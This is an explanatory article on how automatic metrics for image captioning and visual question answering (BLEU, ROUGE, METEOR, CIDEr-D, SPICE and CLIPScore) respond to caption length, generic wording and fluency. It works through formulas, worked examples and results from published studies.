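# Length, Genericness and Fluency Biases in Metrics for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering

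## Scoring captions and visual answers automatically

An image captioning system takes an image and returns a description of it, which may be a sentence or, in recent systems, a paragraph or more. A visual question answering (VQA) system takes an image and a question about it, such as "What color are her eyes?", and returns an answer. Both tasks test how well a model connects images with language, and both have practical uses, the best known of which is helping blind and low-vision people.

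Researchers compare systems by scoring their output. An automatic metric is a program that takes a candidate (the machine-written caption or answer) and returns a number. As Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), researchers use these numbers to decide which captioning model to report as better, so a bias in the metric can become a bias in the ranking.

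The metrics differ in their biases, so the common complaint that they reward long, generic or unnatural text is only partly right. METEOR and the recall-based forms of ROUGE favour longer candidates, while CIDEr-D and exact match (the usual test for short answers) penalise extra words. CLIPScore compares the candidate with the image and uses no human-written text, so it needs a separate analysis.

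People could do the scoring instead, but they are slow. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) had graduate students compare pairs of long captions from 14 models and from human writers. The 6,522 verdicts took an average of 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours in total. The automatic test that the researchers then built costs $4 a run. A developer comparing a dozen versions of one system will nearly always choose the automatic test.

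### The usual test data

Most captioning research relies on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. Crowdworkers wrote five captions for each image (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015). These captions are the references, the texts with which a metric compares the candidate caption. Of the test images, 5,000 have 40 references each, because many metrics agree better with human judgment when they have more references.

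The caption writers were told to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, to leave out unimportant details and not to give people proper names. The resulting references are very uniform in length, averaging 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2 according to *CIDEr-R* (2021). *From Show to Tell* (2021) reports similar averages for other common datasets, such as 10.9 words for Flickr8K and 10.3 for CC3M, though captions in a specialised set of bird photographs average 15.2.

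Older captioning systems learned to write at this length. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara measured averages of 9 to 10 words for ten of them. The six general-purpose vision-language models they tested averaged between 22 and 124 words when not asked to be brief. Human-written descriptions can be longer still. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average of 171.2 words for those in IIW-400, a test set for very detailed captions. These descriptions are hardly the same kind of text as a ten-word COCO reference, and Cheng and colleagues call COCO clearly outdated for testing advanced models.

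VQA answers, by contrast, are very short. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the dataset that set the pattern, collected answers to each question from ten people, who were told to give a brief phrase instead of a sentence. For real photographs, 89.32% of the answers have one word, 6.91% have two and 2.74% have three. Well over a third of the questions take "yes" or "no". This brevity made automatic scoring feasible, since a program can check how many of the ten people gave the same answer.

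Later datasets depart somewhat from this pattern. *Separate and Locate* (2023) reports that about 94% of answers in TextVQA and 96% in ST-VQA, where the system has to read text in the image, are still no longer than roughly three words. In Visual7W, 27% of answers have three words or more. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) warns that matching works badly for longer answers because they can be correctly worded in more ways. Some datasets have paragraph-length answers, including the one in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024).

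### Two families of metrics

Zhang and colleagues sort caption metrics into four groups by how they work: text overlap, similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text or an image), regression on human scores, and judge models (language or vision-language models prompted to grade or compare candidates). *CapProbe* (2026) uses three groups: n-gram metrics, embedding metrics and judges. For questions of length and genericness, it is more useful to group metrics by what they compare the candidate with.

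A reference-based metric scores a candidate by its similarity to the references. BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE are all reference-based, and none of them uses the image. The first three came from machine translation and summarisation, while CIDEr and SPICE were designed for captioning. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that a parser extracts from the sentences.

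A reference-free metric scores the candidate against the image alone. The best-known example is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *CLIPScore* (2021). It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to represent matching images and texts with similar vectors. Tables often list CLIPScore beside BLEU and CIDEr, although those metrics require references. A variant, RefCLIPScore, averages the candidate's similarity to the image with its similarity to the closest reference. Among judge models, CLAIR compares the candidate with references without using the image, while FLEUR can score it from the image alone.

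Each kind of comparison has a weakness. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture for which "Lego figures in the middle of the desert" and "A pyramid with statues of ancient kings" are both valid captions. They share no content words, so a metric that counts shared words would score one of them near zero if the other were the only reference. Comparing a caption with the image avoids that problem, but the score then depends on how well the underlying model relates text to pictures.

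Berger and colleagues also reviewed 314 papers on English image captioning, published in 15 venues between 2010 and 2024, and found 71 different automatic metrics. Since 2015, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE have been used far more than any others. The average paper has reported between four and five metrics since 2019, which leaves little room for anything beyond these five.

This habit has begun to weaken, especially for detailed captions. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to write such captions, relies mainly on evaluations by judge models and reports BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L only "for completeness". Most published comparisons between captioning systems still use the five metrics.

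### Precision, recall and n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. For example, the candidate "a dog runs on the beach" has six single words (1-grams), and five of them, all but "on", also occur in the reference "a brown dog runs along the beach".

Precision is the share of the candidate that matches the reference, here 5/6. Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate covers, here 5/7, because "brown" and "along" are missing. Only two word pairs (2-grams), "dog runs" and "the beach", occur in both sentences, so 2-gram precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/6. Unlike single-word scores, scores based on longer n-grams partly depend on word order.

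Adding "in this picture" to the end of the candidate leaves single-word recall at 5/7 but lowers precision from 5/6 to 5/9, because none of the three new words has a match. If the extra words had included "brown", recall would have gone up. Extra words therefore never lower a recall-based score and sometimes raise it, whereas every unmatched word lowers a precision-based score. Most of the differences in how reference-based metrics treat length stem from this contrast.

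Precision and recall have a second meaning in human evaluation, where raters compare the caption with the picture. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated captions from 1 to 5 for precision, which is how accurate the caption is, and for recall, which is how much of the important content it covers. Their example of a useless caption, "there is something on something", gets full marks for precision and the lowest mark for recall.

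### Length, verbosity, specificity and fluency

Discussions of metric bias often conflate length, verbosity, specificity and fluency. Length is the number of words. Verbosity is the use of extra words that add no information about the image or the answer. A true description is more specific if it fits fewer other images. For example, "small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because every small red chair is a red chair, but not every red chair is small. A generic caption is true but has low specificity. Fluency concerns only the language. The rating instructions in *VELA* (2025) define it as grammatical correctness, naturalness and readability, and tell raters to ignore whether the content is relevant.

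A photograph from the dataset of Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, can serve as an illustration. It shows three girls with a games console. Here are four invented captions for it:

| Caption | Words | Verbosity | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some children are indoors. | 4 | low | low | good |
| What we see in this picture is that some children are indoors. | 12 | high | low | good |
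| Three girls on a white stool play Nintendo Wii with wheel-shaped controllers. | 12 | low | high | good |
| Three girls a white on stool play Wii Nintendo wheel-shaped with controllers. | 12 | low | high, once deciphered | poor |

The last three captions have twelve words each. The padded one would fit as many photographs as the four-word one. The scrambled one has the same words as the caption above it, so a metric that counted only single words would score them the same. If a metric scores the third caption higher than the first, the reason may be its length or its detail, and only a comparison with the second caption can separate the two.

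Kapur and colleagues took one human caption for each of 5,000 COCO images and had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions, a verbose one that added no information and a composite one that combined the content of all five reference captions. Thirty participants then chose between descriptions, and they preferred composite captions to verbose ones of matched length. To measure specificity, the researchers used CLIPScore to rank all 5,000 images by their fit to each caption. The correct image ranked 12th on average for composite captions and 34th for verbose ones. The exact ranks reflect any biases in CLIPScore, but the participants also favored the composite captions.

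Among the original human captions, longer ones were also more specific, but this relation disappeared or reversed in the machine-written text. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. Using word count to measure detail is therefore riskiest for machine-written text, which is most of what metrics now score.

Captions can also be too detailed. Kasai and colleagues deducted half a point from captions that tried to list everything in the picture, even if each item was true and new. This fault differs from verbosity as defined above. Only two captions in their sample, both written by humans, incurred the penalty. Fluency also made little difference to scores, with an average deduction of 0.01 points. They concluded that fluency no longer helps to rank captioning models on COCO, but this finding applies to the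 four systems they tested and is little guide to how a metric would score ungrammatical captions.

### Agreement with people

Of the 314 papers in the survey by Berger and colleagues, 94 (29.9%) also had people evaluate the captions. Every paper from 2010 to 2014 did so, and the share has generally fallen since. Of those 94, only 19 reported statistical significance and only 6 reported agreement between annotators. Most claims of progress thus depend on the metric being accurate. Meta-evaluation tests this by comparing a metric's scores with human judgments.

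This can happen at two levels. Caption-level agreement is how often the metric and people prefer the same caption of a pair. System-level agreement is how closely the metric's ranking of whole systems matches the human ranking. (Where a benchmark has ratings of single captions instead of pairs, researchers correlate the ratings with the metric's scores.)

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of items that both orderings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical orderings give 1 and opposite ones give −1. Spearman's coefficient, which uses the distance between each item's two positions,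 is 0.8 for the same example. Ties require adjusted versions of τ, and many papers report τ multiplied by 100.

A metric can do well at comparing individual captions and badly at ranking systems, or the reverse. If people often prefer the longer caption because it tells them more, a metric that always picks the longer one will agree with them on a good share of pairs. But its mistakes all favour longer captions, so over a whole test set they add up and place the wordiest system too high. A metric with random mistakes might agree with people no more often on individual pairs and still rank the systems correctly, because its errors cancel out. Cheng and colleagues found this sort of gap for METEOR on detailed captions, with decent agreement on individual pairs but noticeably worse agreement on the order of the models.

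System-level figures also rest on very few data points. Hessel and colleagues raised this concern about the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, a standard test with only 12 systems. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so moving one system five places in the ranking changes Kendall's τ by 0.15.

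## How n-gram metrics respond to length

Every n-gram metric counts the matches between a candidate and a reference and divides that count by a normalizing term, which largely determines how the metric treats length. BLEU divides by the length of the candidate, and recall-based ROUGE divides by the length of the reference. METEOR and CIDEr use both lengths.

One example can illustrate all the metrics. The reference is "a brown dog runs along the beach" (seven words). The truncated candidate, "a dog runs" (three words), is accurate but omits the colour and the place. The padded candidate, "in this picture we can see a brown dog runs along the beach" (13 words), puts six words of filler before the complete reference. Only pure recall gives either candidate a perfect score. The metrics differ in which candidate they score lower.

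### BLEU

BLEU starts by computing a precision pₙ for each n-gram length n from 1 to 4. It clips the counts, so an n-gram gets credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) gives the example of the candidate "The The The", which gets credit for one "The" if no reference has more than one.

Precision alone has an obvious loophole: a system can write only the two or three words it is surest of and score 100%. A brevity penalty (BP) is meant to close it. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference:

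BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BLEU-1 uses single words only. BLEU-4, the usual version, takes the geometric mean of all four precisions.

"A dog runs" has a single-word precision of 3/3, but its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/3), or 0.26, so its BLEU-1 score is 0.26. The padded candidate has a precision of 7/13 and no brevity penalty, so it scores 0.54, about twice as high. BLEU penalizes excess length only through precision, which falls gradually. A candidate that contains the whole reference must be twice as long as the reference before BLEU-1 drops to 0.5. Scores fall faster for short candidates, and one half as long as the reference can score at most 0.37.

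BLEU-4 scores this truncated candidate even lower, at zero. Because "a dog runs" skips the word "brown", it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) lists this among the reasons BLEU can be meaningless for single sentences. The padded candidate contains every word sequence in the reference and scores 0.47.

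Vedantam and colleagues also tested BLEU-1 without the brevity penalty, which some earlier captioning papers had left out. They scored each of 48 human descriptions of a photograph of a man fishing against the other 47. The top three were "A man is fishing on a lake", "A man fishing in a canoe" and "man fishing in a canoe". The fuller "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake", which CIDEr ranked first, came eighth. BLEU without the penalty therefore has the opposite length bias from standard BLEU.

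The scores for the dog captions were computed separately for each sentence, whereas researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set. The evaluation server described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* pools the counts over all images and applies one brevity penalty based on the total length. Suppose a test set has two images, each with the dog sentence as its reference, and a system writes the truncated candidate for one and the padded candidate for the other. The candidates total 16 words and the references 14, so there is no penalty. Ten of the 16 words match, so BLEU-1 is 0.63, whereas averaging the two separate scores would give 0.40. Pooling lets a long caption for one image offset a short caption for another, and the penalty applies only when a system's captions are too short in total.

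The brevity penalty also depends on the choice of reference length. When an image has several references, the COCO server uses the one closest in length to the candidate. An eight-word caption therefore incurs no penalty as long as one of the five human captions has eight words, even if the other four have twelve.

### ROUGE and METEOR

The simplest form of ROUGE is pure recall:

ROUGE-N = matched n-grams / n-grams in the references

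This formula does not include the candidate's length. For single words, the truncated candidate gets 3/7, or 0.43, and the padded one 7/7, or 1.00. A list of every word in an English dictionary would also get 1.00. Vedantam and colleagues observed that ROUGE-1 consistently favoured the longer and more detailed of the 48 fishing sentences.

Captioning papers seldom report this version, however. The COCO server uses ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of the reference to get recall R, and by the length of the candidate to get precision P, and combines the two:

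ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. With β = 2, which Vedantam and colleagues describe as the usual value, the truncated candidate scores 0.48 and the padded one 0.85. The padded candidate still scores much higher, but padding now lowers its score.

METEOR works in a similar way, with a more forgiving notion of a match. It pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference, and accepts not only identical words but also words with the same stem ("runs" and "running") and synonyms. From the number of pairs it computes precision and recall. In Banerjee and Lavie's original version:

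Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences, so the second factor lowers the score of scrambled text by up to half. "A dog runs" has two chunks, "a" and "dog runs", and scores 0.39, while the padded candidate has one chunk of seven words and scores 0.92. Of the metrics that use precision at all, METEOR penalizes the filler least.

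Banerjee and Lavie had evidence for this leniency, but the evidence came from translation. On a set of Chinese-to-English translations, they correlated several scores with human ratings of whole systems. Precision alone reached 0.752 and BLEU 0.817, whereas recall alone reached 0.941 and METEOR 0.964. Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe a later version, METEOR 1.5, whose weights they tuned to agree with human rankings of translations. It uses the general form

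Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

where α is the weight on recall. The original formula corresponds to α = 0.9, and the tuned value for English is 0.85. A "universal" setting, learned from over 100,000 human comparisons in eight language directions, is 0.70. The preference for recall has weakened a little over time, then, but it has never gone away.

A weighting learned on translations may not carry over well to captions. A source sentence roughly determines how much its translation should say, so translation systems have little reason to pad their output, and omission is the most important error for a metric to catch. Captioning systems have more room to pad because an image doesn't limit how much a caption can say.

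The formulas for METEOR and ROUGE-L both include precision, so the convenient label "recall-based", used in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) and many other papers, is slightly misleading. If a candidate contains all n words of the reference plus k words of filler, METEOR's original Fmean is 10n / (10n + k). For a ten-word reference, ten words of filler lower Fmean by about 9%, and a hundred halve it.

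### CIDEr and its length penalty

The weight that Vedantam and colleagues gave each n-gram in CIDEr, known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), is the product of two numbers:

g(n-gram) = (its share of the sentence's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images with the n-gram in a reference)

In a dataset of 1,000 images, a phrase that occurs in the references of ten images gets a second factor of log 100, or 4.6. If it occurs in the references of 500 images, the factor is only 0.69, and a word like "a" that turns up for every image gets zero. The weights of all its n-grams make each sentence into a vector. CIDEr then takes the cosine between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common:

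CIDErₙ = average over references of g(c) · g(r) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(r)‖)

The final score is the mean of CIDEr₁ to CIDEr₄.

If every n-gram had the same weight and occurred only once, the cosine would equal the square root of precision times recall, so the two would count equally. On single words, the truncated candidate would score √(3/7), or 0.65, and the padded one √(7/13), or 0.73. With real weights, filler that is common in human captions lowers the cosine only a little, while filler that is rare in the references has a high weight and lowers it more.

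Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the vectors, so plain CIDEr barely penalizes a caption for repeating itself. If a candidate gives the dog sentence twice, in 14 words, each word's share of the caption stays the same and the single-word cosine is 1. With longer n-grams included and equal weights, plain CIDEr is still 0.96. Readers would rate this caption much lower than the sentence given once.

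Vedantam and colleagues noticed this weakness themselves. In a section on gameability, they report that plain CIDEr in some cases gives higher scores when words of higher confidence are repeated over long sentences. A system trained or tuned to raise its CIDEr score could learn to do just that. They therefore proposed a revised metric, CIDEr-D, with three changes. It drops stemming, so that a system has to get the forms of words right. It multiplies the score by a penalty for any difference in length between candidate and reference. And it clips the counts, as BLEU does:

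CIDEr-Dₙ = 10 × average over references of e^(−(c − r)² / 2σ²) × min(g(c), g(r)) · g(r) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(r)‖)

In the exponent, c and r are again the two lengths, and σ is 6 words. The factor of 10 only changes the scale. The penalty factor follows a Gaussian (bell curve), so it drops only slightly for small length differences, then falls quickly, reaching one half at a difference of about seven words.

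Without clipping, one could avoid the length penalty by padding a short caption with repeated words until it is the right length. "A dog runs a dog runs a" has seven words, the same as the reference. Scored on single words with equal weights, it would get 6.4 without clipping, compared with 5.2 for "a dog runs". With clipping, it gets 2.8. The doubled dog sentence, which scored 0.96 out of 1 under plain CIDEr, falls to 2.4 out of 10.

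CIDEr-D's changes make little difference on ordinary sentences. Vedantam and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the rankings from CIDEr and CIDEr-D. This is limited evidence of how the two metrics compare on captions much longer than the references, where the length penalty has the most effect. The changes also don't fully prevent repetition. *CIDEr-R* reports that models trained on CIDEr-D still learn to repeat words.

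For the dog captions, the length factor is e^(−16/72), or 0.80, for the truncated candidate and e^(−36/72), or 0.61, for the padded one. This factor favors the truncated candidate, but the complete score does not, as the table shows. The table also includes a second short candidate, "a brown dog runs", and its CIDEr-D scores give all n-grams equal weight.

| Score | "a dog runs" (3 words) | "a brown dog runs" (4 words) | Padded (13 words) |
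|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 2) | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| METEOR (2005 version) | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| CIDEr-D, length factor only | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| CIDEr-D, single words only | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| CIDEr-D, complete | 1.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

"A dog runs" beats the padded candidate on the length factor and on single words, but loses on the full CIDEr-D score because omitting "brown" leaves only one matching word pair and no matches of three or more words. "A brown dog runs" is also truncated, but its word sequences remain intact, and it beats the padded candidate by a good margin on CIDEr-D. It still clearly loses on ROUGE and METEOR. CIDEr-D therefore penalizes padding more than the other metrics do, but whether a short caption benefits depends on where words are cut.

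*CIDEr-D and short captions.* *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) goes further and states that CIDEr-D promotes short and generic captions. The claim about length needs some qualification, because CIDEr-D promotes captions of the same length as the references. Its Gaussian penalty is the same for a caption three words too short as for one three words too long, and the rest of the formula doesn't favor short captions either. With equal n-gram weights and the reference "a brown dog runs along the beach", the caption "a brown dog runs" scores 5.7, while "in this picture a brown dog runs along the beach" scores 7.1. COCO references average 10.5 words, which is short by present standards.

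The bias against long captions arises because a caption can be at most ten words shorter than a 10.5-word reference but can be a hundred words longer. At 22 words, the lowest average that Sarto and colleagues measured for general-purpose vision-language models, the length factor is about 0.16. At 30 words it is 0.005, and at 55 it is effectively zero. CIDEr-D therefore does not distinguish good detailed captions from bad ones when the references are of COCO length.

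*Controlling Length in Image Captioning* (2020) and *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* evaluate captioning systems with adjustable length using a modified CIDEr, which drops the length penalty and pools the n-gram counts of all the references before comparing. Removing the penalty made differences between long captions visible. One model, given the desired length as a special token, scored well on captions under 20 words, but its scores fell sharply on longer ones, while a second model kept scoring well at greater lengths.

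The same kind of system can be used to check the formulas. In *Fine-grained length controllable video captioning with ordinal embeddings* (2024), models described video clips at set lengths. When the target was five words, all the scores dropped. At 20 words, CIDEr fell on ActivityNet Captions, one of the two datasets, while METEOR, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L were noticeably less affected. The paper attributes the fall in CIDEr to changes in word frequency. If the scores came from CIDEr-D, which Caglayan and colleagues call the popular variant, the Gaussian penalty would be at least as good an explanation.

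### The same facts in 18, 55 and 168 words

Real captions that differ in length usually differ in content too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the content fixed in *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases*. They used RSITMD, a dataset of aerial and satellite images with human captions. A language model extracted ten simple facts from the human captions, each a triplet such as "cars, are parked at, parking lots". It then wrote a short, a medium and a long caption from those facts alone. These averaged 18, 55 and 168 words.

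| Metric | 18 words | 55 words | 168 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 75.2 | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 26.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| METEOR | 39.6 | 25.1 | 12.1 |
| ROUGE | 56.1 | 26.1 | 10.4 |
| SPICE | 60.1 | 30.8 | 11.8 |
| CLIPScore | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.6 |

Chen and colleagues assume that the instructions to the language model guarantee equal content, but this control is imperfect. Ten facts hardly fit into 18 words, and a model that has to stretch ten facts to 168 words may well add details. The short captions probably contain fewer facts than the long ones. If so, the result is even more striking, because every reference-based score in the table fell as the captions got longer.

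Multiplying each BLEU-1 score by the length of the captions gives a rough count of the matching words, assuming that no brevity penalty applied. The count is about 14 for the short captions, 15 for the medium ones and 16 for the long ones. The long captions matched slightly more words than the short ones, but scored an eighth as much because they were nine times as long. BLEU-4 fell by a factor of 43 because longer texts also break up the phrasing of the references.

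It is less obvious why METEOR should fall, given its preference for recall. The formula is easier to read upside down:

1 / Fmean = 0.1/P + 0.9/R

Recall has nine times the weight of precision, but it cannot rise above 1. Once a candidate has covered a short reference, further text can only lower precision, and as P shrinks, the 0.1/P term in the denominator of Fmean grows without limit. If a 100-word candidate contains all of a ten-word reference, recall is 1 and precision is 0.1, so Fmean is 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.53. With the weights of METEOR 1.5, it is 0.43. For still longer candidates, Fmean approaches ten times the precision, so doubling the length nearly halves the score, as under BLEU-1.

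METEOR therefore favours longer captions as long as the extra words still match the reference, and a moderate amount of filler does little harm to the score. Beyond that, the score falls with length, though more slowly than those of the other metrics. From the short to the long captions, METEOR fell by a factor of 3.3, ROUGE by 5.4 and BLEU-1 by 8. The effect depends on the candidate's length relative to the reference. A 168-word caption compared with a 168-word human description would not lose precision in this way, so METEOR can behave quite differently when it ranks modern systems on detailed captions.

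The same explanation fits the ROUGE row if the score is an F-measure such as ROUGE-L, because recall alone could hardly have fallen fivefold while the number of matching words held steady.

*Length-Controllable Image Captioning* (2020) calls SPICE, which does not count n-grams, robust to candidate length and recommends it for judging long captions. That paper worked on COCO with captions of adjustable length. In the remote-sensing test, however, SPICE fell by a factor of five, almost as much as ROUGE, so it is evidently not robust for captions of 168 words.

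Only CLIPScore, which uses no references, stayed level, partly because its input is limited. The CLIP model accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it could have processed less than half of a 168-word caption. Chen and colleagues consider the metric unreliable for dense descriptions for this reason.

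## Why agreement with several references favours generic captions

Two captions of the same length can score very differently, depending on which facts they mention. *Compare and Reweight* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows four of the human captions for a COCO photograph of a living room. All four contain the word "room" and two mention a table, but the book shelf, the chairs, the modern theme and the wooden floor each appear in only one. Similarly, the captions for a second living room all contain "living room" and two mention furniture, but the Persian rug, the curtains, the brown walls and the sunlight each appear in only one.

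People tend to agree on the main subject of a picture but differ on the details they add, so a true detail in a candidate caption usually matches few of the references, while the name of the main subject matches nearly all of them. For example, a standard captioning model described two different photographs as "A living room with a couch and a table", a caption that would also fit thousands of other living rooms.

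How much a metric favours generic captions depends on how it combines the references. CIDEr averages over all of them, BLEU accepts a match with any of them, METEOR and ROUGE-L use the best match, and SPICE merges them into one description. Of these metrics, CIDEr most heavily penalises details that few people mention.

### What a detail costs under CIDEr

CIDEr gives every n-gram a weight, takes the cosine between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector, and averages the results. Suppose that a candidate consists of k n-grams, each with weight 1, and that every reference contains all of them. The candidate's vector then has length √k. If each reference's vector has length R, the average cosine is

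score before = k / (√k · R) = √k / R

Now add a true detail, a single n-gram with weight a, which appears in a share p of the references. The candidate's vector grows to √(k + a²). The overlap is k + a² with the references that contain the detail and still k with the others, so on average it is k + pa²:

score after = (k + pa²) / (√(k + a²) · R)

R cancels out of the comparison, and after squaring both sides and simplifying, the score rises only if

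2p + p²a²/k > 1

If at least half of the references contain the detail, the first term alone is at least 1 and any weight is enough. Below one half, the weight must be large enough to bring the sum above 1. With k = 8 and one reference in five (p = 0.2), the condition becomes 0.4 + 0.005a² > 1, so the detail must weigh more than about 11 times as much as an ordinary n-gram in the caption. The table gives the change in score for k = 8.

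| References with the detail | Change if a = 1 | Change if a = 3 | Weight needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −3% | −16% | 11 |
| 2 of 5 | −1% | −0.5% | 3.2 |
| 3 of 5 | +1% | +15% | any |
| 4 of 5 | +4% | +30% | any |

A weight of 11 is hard to reach. In a test set of 5,000 images, the rarest n-gram occurs in the references of one image and has a rarity factor of log 5,000, or 8.5. An n-gram that occurs for one image in ten has a factor of 2.3, which gives a ratio of only 3.7. For a ratio of 11, the ordinary n-grams would have to occur for about 46% of all images, which is likely only for words like "a" and "with".

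Rare-word weighting softens the bias towards generic captions. With a = 1, a detail must appear in about 49% of the references to raise the score, and with a = 3 it must appear in 41%. The weighting also increases the penalty for leaving out a rare word that most people use, such as "giraffe" for a picture of a giraffe. But when only one reference in five has the detail, tripling its weight makes the loss from including it larger, because the longer candidate vector lowers the score more than the one match raises it. CIDEr therefore encourages specific words mainly when people agree on them.

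This calculation is simplified. Real captions share only some n-grams with each reference, one added word changes several n-grams at once, and CIDEr-D also has a length penalty. Holding R fixed also overstates the benefit of including the detail, since mentioning the Persian rug makes a reference's vector longer, which reduces the value of a match. At the opposite extreme, where the references are identical except that some contain the detail, the score rises only if more than half of them contain it, whatever its weight. Most real cases should fall between these two.

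Agreement with several references does not make the vaguest caption score highest. Vedantam and colleagues used CIDEr to rank 48 human descriptions of a man fishing. "There is a man in the canoe" came 41st and "A small boat in the middle of the lake" came 44th. A sentence that added a tranquil morning came 38th, and one that added the surrounding hills came 26th. The top sentences mentioned only the man, the fishing, the canoe and the lake.

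### What is human-like and what people like

Vedantam and colleagues would not regard favouring generic captions as a fault. They built CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write, and they note that the closest caption is often not the one people judge to be better.

To test whether CIDEr captures consensus, the researchers showed workers a reference and two candidate captions, without the picture, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They repeated this with up to 48 references and counted the candidate that won more comparisons as closer to the consensus. On PASCAL-50S, a set of 1,000 photographs with 50 captions each, CIDEr picked the same winner as the workers for 84% of the pairs. In a stricter version, which used half of the references to predict the verdict from the other half, CIDEr's accuracy was 82% and people's was 90%.

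Vedantam and colleagues also showed workers the picture and asked which of two captions was better. The workers often favoured the longer one. The researchers preferred the similarity question because it avoids an arbitrary decision about how to weigh grammar, accuracy and coverage against each other. Their data collection also encouraged agreement. They asked caption writers for descriptions that others were likely to give, and one of their sample reasons for rejecting a caption was that other people probably wouldn't describe the scene that way.

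This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it is less help to someone who uses CIDEr to decide which system writes better captions, which is how researchers mostly use it. A caption can also resemble the consensus without resembling what a person would write. Each of the four human captions for the first living room contains something the other three lack, so a caption with only shared content is closer to the average than any of them, and in that respect less like them.

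### Metrics that need only one matching reference

BLEU counts an n-gram as matched if any single reference contains it. If one person in ten would mention a certain detail and the references are independent, the chance that at least one of five contains it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with 40 references it is 99%. CIDEr averages over references, and the expected share that contain the detail stays at 10% however many there are. Collecting more references therefore makes an unusual detail more likely to be matched under BLEU but does little to raise its expected credit under CIDEr.

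With the usual five references, however, BLEU still discourages many details. An extra word raises the expected single-word precision only if its chance of a match is higher than the caption's current precision. *Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (Lindh, Ross et al., 2018) reports a BLEU-1 of 0.746 for a strong COCO captioner. At that level, a new word needs roughly a 75% chance of matching at least one of the five references, so about one person in four would have to use it.

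Longer n-grams further lower the score of a caption with a true adjective that no reference contains, because the extra word breaks up sequences that would otherwise match. If the reference is "a brown dog runs along the beach" and the candidate correctly adds that the dog is wet, "a brown wet dog runs along the beach", seven of the candidate's eight words match, but only two of its five four-word sequences do. BLEU-4 falls from 1.00 to 0.59, while the 2005 version of METEOR falls only to 0.97 because it gives precision little weight.

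### SPICE and the purple flower

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, wanted to get away from shared phrases altogether. They point out that "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe very different images but have five consecutive words in common. SPICE compares the facts in the sentences instead. A parser finds the grammatical relations between the words, and a set of rules turns these into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations. The first sentence yields six facts:

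- girl
- court
- girl, young
- girl, standing
- court, tennis
- girl, on top of, court

SPICE extracts the facts from every reference in the same way and merges them into one graph. Two facts match if their words have the same root form or if WordNet, a dictionary database, lists them as synonyms. There is no partial credit. With M for the number of matches, C for the number of facts in the candidate and T for the number in the merged graph, precision is M/C, recall is M/T, and the score combines them equally:

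SPICE = 2M / (C + T)

Lindh and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem of generic captions. If a candidate caption correctly describes a flower as purple but the references omit the colour, SPICE counts the colour as an error, so a system can avoid the risk by leaving colours out.

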